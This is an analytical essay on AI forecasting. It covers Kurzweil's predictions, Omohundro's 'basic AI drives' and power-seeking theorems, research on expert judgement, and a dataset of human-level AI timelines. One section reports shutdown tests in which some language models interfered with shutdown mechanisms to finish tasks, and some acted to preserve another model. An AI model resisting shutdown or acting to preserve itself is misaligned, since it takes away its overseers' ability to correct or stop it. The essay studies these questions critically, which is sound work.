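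In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argues that his own vision would still have been "essentially correct". A four-year error would be small for a forecast made 27 years ahead, and few of AI's founders came as close. But he agreed to a date, and the bet is useful because he can't judge the result himself. A pass would also mean less now than either man expected in 2002. Under their rules it counts as a sign of human-level intelligence, but CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from an AI research centre at Cambridge, notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

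The book presents its claims about 2099 partly as a story in which a woman called Molly describes her life as humans and machines gradually merge. Armstrong and colleagues extracted two predictions from it. The first is that people will see feelings even in machines that are not much like people. This looks safe, since people have attributed feelings to storms and trees, and to chatbots as early as the 1960s. The second is that humans and AIs will get on over the long term, and that social ties will hold their shared society together. Critics object that an AI's mind might be so alien that the pressures that restrain people would not affect it.

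## Omohundro's claim that AI systems will develop common drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully, because protecting itself and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Kurzweil's story of humans and machines living together depends on social ties restraining the machines, but Omohundro expected restraint only if designers took great care to build it in.

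### The chess robot

Omohundro summarised his argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it the goal of surviving or becoming rich. It predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

Such a robot has a reason to improve itself, since a more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game. But a careless change to its software might alter its goal and stop it from playing chess. Omohundro therefore expected it to study its own workings, state its goal explicitly and guard that goal against change. It would also try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. Finally, it would acquire energy, matter and other resources regardless of whom it hurt. *Rational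 agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot would have a motive to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors.

Omohundro allowed some exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals if showing its rivals the change would deter them from attacking.

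### From circular preferences to expected utility

The robot's designers may have left its goal implicit in complicated software. Omohundro thought the robot would convert that goal into a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an action with an even chance of 10 units or nothing has an expected utility of 5.

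He argued that an agent that chooses in any other way can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. The simplest case is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers. It starts in Chicago with $100. It pays $1 to go to New York, another to go to Memphis and a third to return to Chicago. It now has $97 and still prefers New York. After 33 rounds it has $1 left. No utility function that scores only the three cities could produce these choices, because each city in the circle would need a higher score than the one before it.

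Omohundro pointed out that competitors exploit such weaknesses, which pushes companies and animals towards consistency, but only where somebody is already exploiting a weakness. An AI that can inspect its own design could look for all of its weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and he expected it to remove any that did not take too many resources to fix.

The example doesn't show that an agent must maximise expected utility. Without the cycle, the agent would have a consistent ranking of three cities, but a ranking does not determine which gambles it should accept. Omohundro relied on a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires further conditions, including that the agent can compare every pair of options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that the threat of sure losses would eliminate every agent that doesn't maximise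 expected utility, although he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own analysis. An agent that had lost $3 could also notice that it was back in Chicago and refuse to trade again, even though its preferences were still circular.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Armstrong and colleagues classified Omohundro's thesis as a metastatement because it is a general claim about AI systems rather than a particular project or date. They thought it rested on philosophical argument and on Omohundro's judgement as an expert in mathematics and machine learning. Omohundro also implicitly uses the outside view, since he groups all utility maximisers together and expects them to behave alike.

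Armstrong and colleagues then split the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. The chess robot is good evidence for the weak claim, because each change makes the robot better at chess and so fits its original goal. They considered this claim nearly certain. But a plausible account of how something could happen doesn't show how often it would happen, so the strong claim needs extra premises.

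Omohundro made the strong claim that the drives would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". This is hard to refute, because if an AI lacks the drives, a supporter can reply that it is not advanced enough or that its designers counteracted them. To test the claim, someone would have to specify beforehand how advanced a system must be and what counts as counteracting a drive.

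### What the strong claim takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues looked for counterexamples among humans. People are not expected utility maximisers, though financial traders during working hours may come closest. Many people turn down high-powered careers, and some distrust cleverness. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person "more fit to act for Satan". Anyone who accepts the strong claim must therefore believe either that AIs will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

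Omohundro had used humans to support his claim, mentioning in his talk that human self-improvement was an $8 billion industry. But that spending shows only that some people want to improve, which Armstrong and colleagues did not deny. Their comparison with humans is weakest for self-protection, since most people do try hard to stay alive.

Limited computation is another difficulty. As Omohundro acknowledged, no real machine can work out the expected utility of every possible action, so an AI would get only part of the benefit of becoming rational. It might also lose a great deal. A strict maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. If an AI valued both chess and its opponents' welfare but left welfare out when it wrote its utility function, it would lose that value, perhaps for ever. An AI that did not fully understand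 its own values would have good reason to avoid the risk of writing an incomplete function.

Exploitation is not always expensive, either. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely trade in circles until they are bankrupt. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that agents would face the most pressure to become strict maximisers in a very competitive environment, and that agents elsewhere might even agree not to become strict maximisers for the sake of the group.

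The strong claim also assumes simple goals. Any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. The traveller going round in circles could be maximising the number of trips. We can therefore predict very little from calling an AI a utility maximiser until somebody describes the function. The chess robot is dangerous because it cares only about chess. If it also cared enough about not hurting people, robbing banks would no longer be worthwhile.

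Armstrong and colleagues thought AI systems were fairly likely to have simple goals, because human morality seemed very hard to encode. Language models have since weakened that reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which nobody had to write into it as a formula. However, a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do when it had the means to act.

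Armstrong and colleagues also suggested treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers could use it to explain how and why a particular AI would behave differently from the model. This is a sensible use of the paper, but it means giving up the claim that almost all advanced systems will have the drives.

### What the critics' failures are worth

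The 2014 study offers another argument for Omohundro's thesis, and for the similar thesis that AIs will be dangerous unless people program them exceptionally well. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time defenders had found a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that any new counterargument is probably wrong too, especially if it seems obvious, though they did not regard this as proof.

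The inference Armstrong and colleagues draw from the failed proposals is a good reason to distrust quick fixes, but it adds little to the case for the strong claim. A flaw in a safety measure shows that the measure might fail, but not how many AIs would need it. Some of the failed proposals were questions from conference audiences, and the study gives no count of them. The defenders were also hardly neutral judges of their own replies. Searle also had an answer to every objection to the Chinese room, and Armstrong and colleagues did not count that in his favour.

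The critics' anger is also weak evidence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him. He thought the argument was so simple that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. In the nephew's version, a chess-playing robot can't play when switched off, so it should try to stay on. This gives the robot a reason to protect itself, but doesn't establish that this reason would outweigh all others.

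### Counting reward functions

Philosophers now call Omohundro's idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

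POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

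Turner and colleagues make their argument about shutdown by counting reward assignments. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run can stay for ever in a left room, a right room or shutdown. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on is best in 99 per cent of the assignments. They proved a general version, in which actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal for most reward functions.

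Even in this theory, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small example, an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than one that leads to a state with power 2/3.

The original theorems assume perfect optimisers, which no real AI will be. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. This partly answers the objection about limited computation, since the tendency to seek power no longer depends on perfect calculation. The argument still relies on counting possible targets, although engineers do not choose an AI's goals at random.

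Thorstad illustrates this problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in one of which it might count sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, Dreamland contains the best state in 80 per cent of the assignments, so by the same counting, most agents should now be expected to choose it. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

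### Useful goals and pursued goals

Thorstad objects more broadly that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors. Both objections challenge the assumption about strong drives and simple goals that Armstrong and colleagues identified in 2014.

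Other philosophers have examined more strictly which of the drives to expect. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds that rational choice still favours some kinds of action, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. This supports Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their goals. According to Tarsney, however, Gallow does not count power-seeking as a convergent goal.

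*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also rejects the proposed drive to protect goals, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about the agent after the change, but it is less convincing about the chess robot beforehand, which still has its goal and can foresee that a change would mean less chess.

Tarsney defends part of Omohundro's idea. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in at least some sense, but that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, if one option brings more money and another more time, the agent's goals may determine which gives it more power. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the case that worries Omohundro's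 supporters most.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Omohundro had no advanced AI systems to test in 2008. Researchers have since looked for self-preservation in language models, at first by asking them questions. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals. They also found that models with more training on human feedback expressed more desire to avoid shutdown.

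Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, later tested models' behaviour by giving them tools and a task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the rate of resistance reached 97 per cent even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

In another test, the TBSP benchmark, a model decides whether new software should replace old software. It plays the old software in one version and the new software in the other. Researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents drawbacks to switching when it plays the old software, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it plays the new software.

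Researchers disagree about the cause of such behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, sums up one side of the dispute. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may simply prioritise the first instruction. The 97 per cent figure makes a misunderstanding less likely, but two clear instructions can still conflict. The other main explanation is that rewarding a model for finishing tasks during training may teach it to get round anything that stops it, including an off switch.

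The training explanation is close to Omohundro's, because a model that stays on to finish a task is behaving like the chess robot. A model might also resist shutdown because it learned from many stories in which people and machines fight to survive, which would have little to do with its goal. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that some models act to preserve another model, which is harder to explain as a means of finishing their own tasks.

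These results mainly support the weak claim, by showing that behaviour like self-protection can appear in systems whose designers did not ask for it, though the behaviour alone does not establish a motive. They do not test Omohundro's longer argument, in which an AI rewrites itself as an expected utility maximiser.

The strong claim is about how common and how powerful the drives would be across AI systems of any design. The 97 per cent figure is the highest rate in one kind of test, and all the models tested were language models with broadly similar training. Shutdown tests also provide little evidence about whether a system would seek resources at other people's expense.

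Attempts to remove the behaviour will not settle the strong claim either, because Omohundro predicted the drives only for systems in which nobody has counteracted them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* investigates whether adjusting a small model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown without changing its answers to other questions. Such methods will make AI safer if they work, but they will not test his prediction.

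## Whose expertise counts: engineers, philosophers and the conditions for good judgement

Omohundro was an expert in mathematics and machine learning, but his claim about AI drives rests mostly on a philosophical argument. Dreyfus and Searle were philosophers who made claims about computer programs. To decide how far to trust any of them, it helps to know when experts judge well. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly in fields unrelated to AI.

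### When experts judge well

Psychologists who studied decisions kept finding that experts' judgements were biased and inconsistent, while cognitive scientists found experts better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had chosen. The decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had looked at people who study things that stay the same, such as physicists.

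Shanteau found evidence of skill in astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein called such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and thought it was the rule. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

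Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how professionals such as firefighters get things right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that indicate what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in newborn intensive care could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

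Experience can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and every case seemed to confirm his intuition. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is.

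Philip Tetlock tested experts in a much less predictable environment than a hospital ward. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected 82,361 predictions from them over about two decades. *21 Expert Political judgment* explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was. Their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought this was because large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

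This result is narrower than it may look, because the non-specialists who matched the specialists in Tetlock's book were mostly other professionals answering questions outside their own fields. Undergraduates at Berkeley did very badly, according to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. A good general education therefore seems to have helped, but specialising did not. The review also mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with only a few possible answers make random guessing look good. Simple rules that extend past trends are a fairer comparison, but the experts did poorly against those too.

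Some experts made better predictions than others. Tetlock called experts who drew on many ideas foxes and those who relied on one big idea hedgehogs. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the foxes had modest but real insight, but formal statistical models did better than any of the humans.

Tetlock later had more success with shorter-range questions. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions concerned events between a month and a year away. The forecasters could therefore learn from their mistakes during the tournament, an opportunity that somebody forecasting human-level AI in 1960 did not have.

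Simple formulas often do better than experienced professionals. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Each study compared professionals' judgements with a fixed procedure, on matters such as suicide attempts, job turnover and university grades. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

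Much of this advantage comes from consistency. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It weighted the scores roughly as the clinician did, but it always gave the same diagnosis to patients with the same scores.

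### Improving a chess program and dating human-level AI

Shanteau also listed ten features of a task that help experts judge well. The table applies his list, as Armstrong and colleagues reproduce it, to two tasks an AI researcher might do.

| Feature that favours good judgement | Improving a chess program | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| The situation stays the same | The rules of chess are fixed | Methods, hardware and funding keep changing |
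| Judgements concern things, not behaviour | The program is a thing | Partly about what researchers and funders will do |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | They agree on who won | They define human-level AI differently |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Often | Not on the record so far |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Thousands of test games | One arrival |
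| Feedback is available | Within hours or days | After decades, if at all |
| Objective analysis is possible | Win rates | Mostly opinion |
| The problem can be split into parts | Search and evaluation of positions | Possible, but nobody is sure what all the parts are |
| Decision aids are common | Ratings and test positions | Few apart from trend lines |

Chess programming has nearly all the features that favour good expert judgement. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) thought that predicting when human-level AI will arrive clearly has only one of them, which is that people expect errors. They weren't sure whether such a forecast concerns things or behaviour.

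A programmer who changes how a chess program evaluates positions can play the new version against the old one and see which wins. After a few years of this, the programmer should be good at guessing which changes will help. But this isn't practice at predicting when a machine will match people at everything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Expertise*, a 1996 review by Anders Ericsson and Andreas Lehmann found that experts' superior performance often transfers little outside a narrow field.

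Herbert Simon's research helps explain why his ten-year forecasts deserved little trust. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about ten years of serious play. Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's later definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" of something in memory. When Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, nobody had a similar case to remember. His work on programs could help him choose which heuristic to try next, but he had not learned from it how long such projects take to finish.

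Technical knowledge can still help a forecaster. People who build programs know what the best ones still can't do, and several early sceptics, including Bar-Hillel and Shannon, drew on this knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala also note that experts can make forecasting easier by splitting the task into parts or by publishing shorter-range predictions that test their judgement. They were surprised by how many experts did neither. Their two examples of forecasts based only on the predictor's feelings were I. J. Good's 1962 paper and a 2007 manuscript by Armstrong.

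### Effort and insight

Whether anyone can predict when a technical achievement will happen also depends on what is still needed to reach it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is putting enough work and money into a problem, and insight, which is finding a new and unexpected idea. They think people predict grind fairly well. Managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't working on it themselves. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date.

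Insight is much harder to predict. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove it. A forecaster of AI may not even know which ideas are missing, whereas mathematicians know exactly what they need to prove.

The length of a job made up of many small tasks is easier to predict than the wait for a single idea. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes 0.3 years on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 years, and delays in one task don't affect the others. The whole job takes 30 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3 years, so there is an 80 per cent chance that it will take between about 26 and 34 years. Now suppose the job needs only one idea, which has the same small chance of occurring to somebody each year, and the average wait is again 30 years. The 80 per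 cent range is then about 3 to 69 years. Real projects are less predictable than the first example because a single problem can delay many tasks at once.

Many forecasters assumed that AI needed only steady work, without new ideas. They estimated the computing power of a brain and used Moore's law to work out when computers would match it. This may give a good date for the hardware, but forecasters also have to justify the assumption that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often left this step out. Armstrong and Sotala thought Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to scan and simulate a brain was one of the few that made a convincing case.

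In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser quotes, John McCarthy said that future work on AI would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and might take five to 500 years. A range that wide is of little use for planning, but it is consistent with his view that AI needed insight.

The history of neural networks shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether progress will take more effort or new insight. Researchers had the basic idea by the 1950s, and much of the later improvement came from more data and faster chips. But they also had to find practical ways to train networks with many layers, and in 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design that most language models use. A forecaster in 1960 who believed that neural networks only needed bigger computers would have been partly right, but would have had no good way of knowing that they also needed new methods.

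### What philosophers are expert in

Philosophers have no special training in estimating how long technical work will take. But they might be good at finding the hidden assumptions in an argument, and they might have reliable intuitions about imaginary cases, such as the man in the Chinese room. Both skills matter for predictions about AI.

Philosophers have fairly good conditions for learning to find hidden assumptions. Those who claim that an argument needs an unstated premise soon hear from colleagues who disagree. Anyone can check the claim by asking whether the conclusion still follows without the premise. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that making arguments rigorous may be philosophy's greatest contribution to knowledge, though they note that every rational field does it too. Dreyfus used this skill when he noticed how much of their planning program's thinking Newell, Shaw and Simon had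 done themselves.

There is some indirect experimental evidence that philosophers are good at questioning what seems obvious. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5, and about half the students at leading American universities get it wrong. In *Philosophical Temperament* (2010), Jonathan Livengood and colleagues used puzzles of this kind to study more than 4,000 people, and found that philosophers resisted the tempting answer more often than other people with a similar level of education. Perhaps reflective people choose to study philosophy, in which case the training may explain little of the difference.

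Intuitions about imaginary cases are harder to train because nobody can check them independently. A philosopher who judges that the Chinese room understands nothing will never find out whether that is correct, and other philosophers who agree or disagree have only their own intuitions to go on. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues used psychological research on expertise to argue that philosophers could not simply assume their intuitions were better than other people's.

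Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman then tested professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected other people's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

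In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They made some participants wait and think about other versions of the case before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented. They also described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost, and the wording influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics. Even philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion about it before the study, did no better.

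Other experiments have found slightly more evidence that philosophers have expert judgement. In *Intuitive Expertise and Intuitions about Knowledge* (2016), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found that specialists in the theory of knowledge had better intuitions than laypeople in some respects. But the specialists did not always share their field's accepted view. In stories where a man looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, the textbook verdict is that he doesn't know it is a barn, but the specialists tended to say that he does. In a 2022 paper, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases and found that the ethicists were slightly less biased in some cases.

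Timothy Williamson defended philosophical expertise in 2011 by arguing that the burden of proof was on the critics, whose evidence at the time came mostly from people with no philosophical training. The later experiments on philosophers weaken this defence. Regina Rini objected in 2015 that philosophers already knew the dilemmas in these experiments, so they weren't doing the same task as everybody else. She is right that unfamiliar cases would make a better test. However, a philosopher who recalls a settled view should give the same answer whatever order the dilemmas come in, so familiarity does not easily explain the results.

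Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have separately argued that philosophers rely much less on intuitions about cases than their critics suppose, because they also give arguments for their verdicts. This may be the best reply to those critics, and it fits Searle, who spent much of his paper answering objections. But if the verdicts rest on arguments, readers can assess those arguments without deferring to the philosopher's judgement. Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing non-experts' predictions in the same way.

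None of these experiments tested whether machines understand, so they are only indirect evidence about the Chinese room. Disagreement among philosophers is a more direct reason for caution. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training cannot explain why one of them is right. In the 2020 survey, most philosophers agreed with Searle about the room, but a substantial minority did not.

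### The cases compared

The table compares the six cases. The methods are the main ones that Armstrong and colleagues named, except in Turing's case, which was not among their five case studies.

| Predictor | Training or background | Type of claim | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Mathematics and computing | Timeline | Expert judgement | Performance forecast came true about 25 years late |
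| Dartmouth organisers, 1955 | Mathematics and engineering | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view | Joint work never happened, and progress was much slower than they hoped |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Philosophy | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical arguments | Largely right about the methods of the 1960s, wrong about digital computers |
| Searle, 1980 | Philosophy | Issues and metastatements, scenario | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement | Main claim sets no limit on performance, and the extracted predictions are poor tests of it |
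| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computing and business | Timelines and scenarios | Models, expert judgement | Panels judged 42 per cent of verdicts for 2009 and 24 per cent for 2019 at least weakly true |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Mathematics and machine learning | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement | Some support for the weak claim, no test of the strong one |

The philosophers' seemingly better record is hard to compare with the engineers' because the two groups made different kinds of claim. Turing and Kurzweil gave dates, which made it easy to see that they had been too early, whereas Dreyfus and Searle gave no dates for human-level AI. When Dreyfus made a definite claim about the limits of digital computers, he was wrong. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of training from the effect of the type of claim, and these six were not picked at random.

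### Who counts as an expert

Armstrong and colleagues classify Searle's judgement as expert and Dreyfus's as non-expert, although both were philosophers without training in AI. They describe Dreyfus as an "intelligent outsider" and write that nothing in his background suggested specific expertise in theories of mind and consciousness.

Dreyfus had relevant training when he wrote his 1965 report, which is largely about how people recognise patterns and notice things at the edge of attention. In 1964 he completed a Harvard dissertation on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of perception, and he and Patricia Dreyfus published a translation of essays by Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who is best known for his work on perception. Dreyfus's best-known work on skill, the five-stage account of how people become experts that he wrote with his brother Stuart, was not published until 1980, so it cannot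 count towards his qualifications in 1965.

Armstrong and colleagues were right that Dreyfus had no background in AI, but they also noted that he seemed "very knowledgeable about progress and work in AI". They suggested that his success might show the value of philosophers' skills to the field, which would make little sense if his training in philosophy had nothing to do with what he got right.

The best defence of the two labels is that expertise depends on the claim as well as the person. Searle's main claim was that running a program is not enough for understanding, a question in the philosophy of mind and language, his own subject. Dreyfus's main forecast was that a technical research programme would stall, and philosophers have no training in judging that. Armstrong and colleagues likewise count Kurzweil as an expert on computing but as a non-expert on evolution and the history of the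 universe.

This defence works for the Chinese room argument, but not for the predictions that Armstrong and colleagues extracted from Searle's paper. Whether symbolic AI would succeed and whether brain-like components would help were technical questions, on which Searle was as much an outsider as Dreyfus. Dreyfus, in turn, was within his own subject when he described how people think. If expertise were judged claim by claim, both philosophers would be experts on some of what they wrote and outsiders on the rest. The same applies to Omohundro, whose judgement Armstrong and colleagues call expert while noting that he had no direct expertise in philosophy, on which his argument partly relied.

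It is also hard to define "expert" for forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala counted people as experts if they worked in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development. Larrick and Feiler's definition of expertise, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, includes reproducibly superior performance, though they note that some researchers go by credentials or reputation. By the stricter definition, nobody in 1965 was an expert at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because nobody had ever done it successfully.

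Labels can also distort how people read an argument. Armstrong and colleagues warn of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is impressive in one way is impressive in others. They recommend reading a non-expert's prediction without knowing who wrote it. If that's impossible, the reader can imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber wrote it, and see whether the argument seems better or worse. The exercise would be just as useful for Simon and Newell's forecasts, which people may have believed partly because of who made them.

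### Two general conclusions from five cases

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from their case studies that all the predictors were overconfident, and that predictions from models were better than those based only on expert intuition.

Measuring overconfidence normally requires probabilities, but the five predictions included none, so Armstrong and colleagues had to judge it from the wording and the outcome. The charge of overconfidence seems fair against Dreyfus's claims about digital computers, Kurzweil's marking of his own forecasts, and Omohundro's claim about systems of any design. It is much weaker against the Dartmouth organisers. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the full proposal did not give an impression of "excessive optimism or overconfidence", then criticised the organisers' overconfidence two paragraphs later. They identified no overconfident forecast by Searle.

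Their choice of famous predictions also favours this conclusion, because a careful prediction like Licklider's is less likely to become famous than a bold one. Tetlock's study is better evidence that experts tend to be overconfident, because he collected forecasts before anyone knew which would become famous and asked for numbers he could score.

The conclusion about models has even less support from the five cases. Testing it would require at least one prediction from a model and one from intuition alone, about similar events. Only Kurzweil used numerical trends to set dates, and the panels scored his trends and his guesses about society together. Armstrong and colleagues judged the broader of his two models almost certainly wrong. None of the other four predictions came from intuition alone, since even the Dartmouth organisers had past successes to extrapolate from. Dreyfus made one of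 the more accurate predictions, his warning about the methods of the time, without a numerical model.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to have relied more on psychological research, including the review by Grove and colleagues. But the formulas in that review predicted kinds of outcomes that had already happened many times, such as patients' diagnoses or students' grades. Kahneman and Klein list what such a formula needs, including a body of similar cases, a reliably measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change, none of which a forecaster of human-level AI has. Hanson's growth model had explicit equations, but its date for the next transition varied by more than a century, depending on how he counted.

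## The 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and the error in their analysis

Six famous predictions cannot show how well experts in general estimate when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala analysed a much larger collection and concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. That conclusion, which became the study's best-known result, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Most of the study's other findings do not depend on that column.

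### Turning statements into dates

On behalf of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, dating from Turing's 1950 paper to 2012. Many were arguments with no date, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

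Very few of these forecasters gave both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. *AI timeline prediction data* (2012) explains that he used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the middle answer of a survey. If someone had predicted only AI below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He thought this was fair because there were about as many forecasts of one kind as of the other.

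He also had to decide what some phrases meant. A forecast made in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" could be dated to 2015, the midpoint of the range, or to 2030, its end. The choice matters because the study's main pattern is a cluster of forecasts 16 to 25 years ahead. "Within forty years" falls inside that cluster only if the coder uses the midpoint, and "within twenty years" only if the coder uses the end date.

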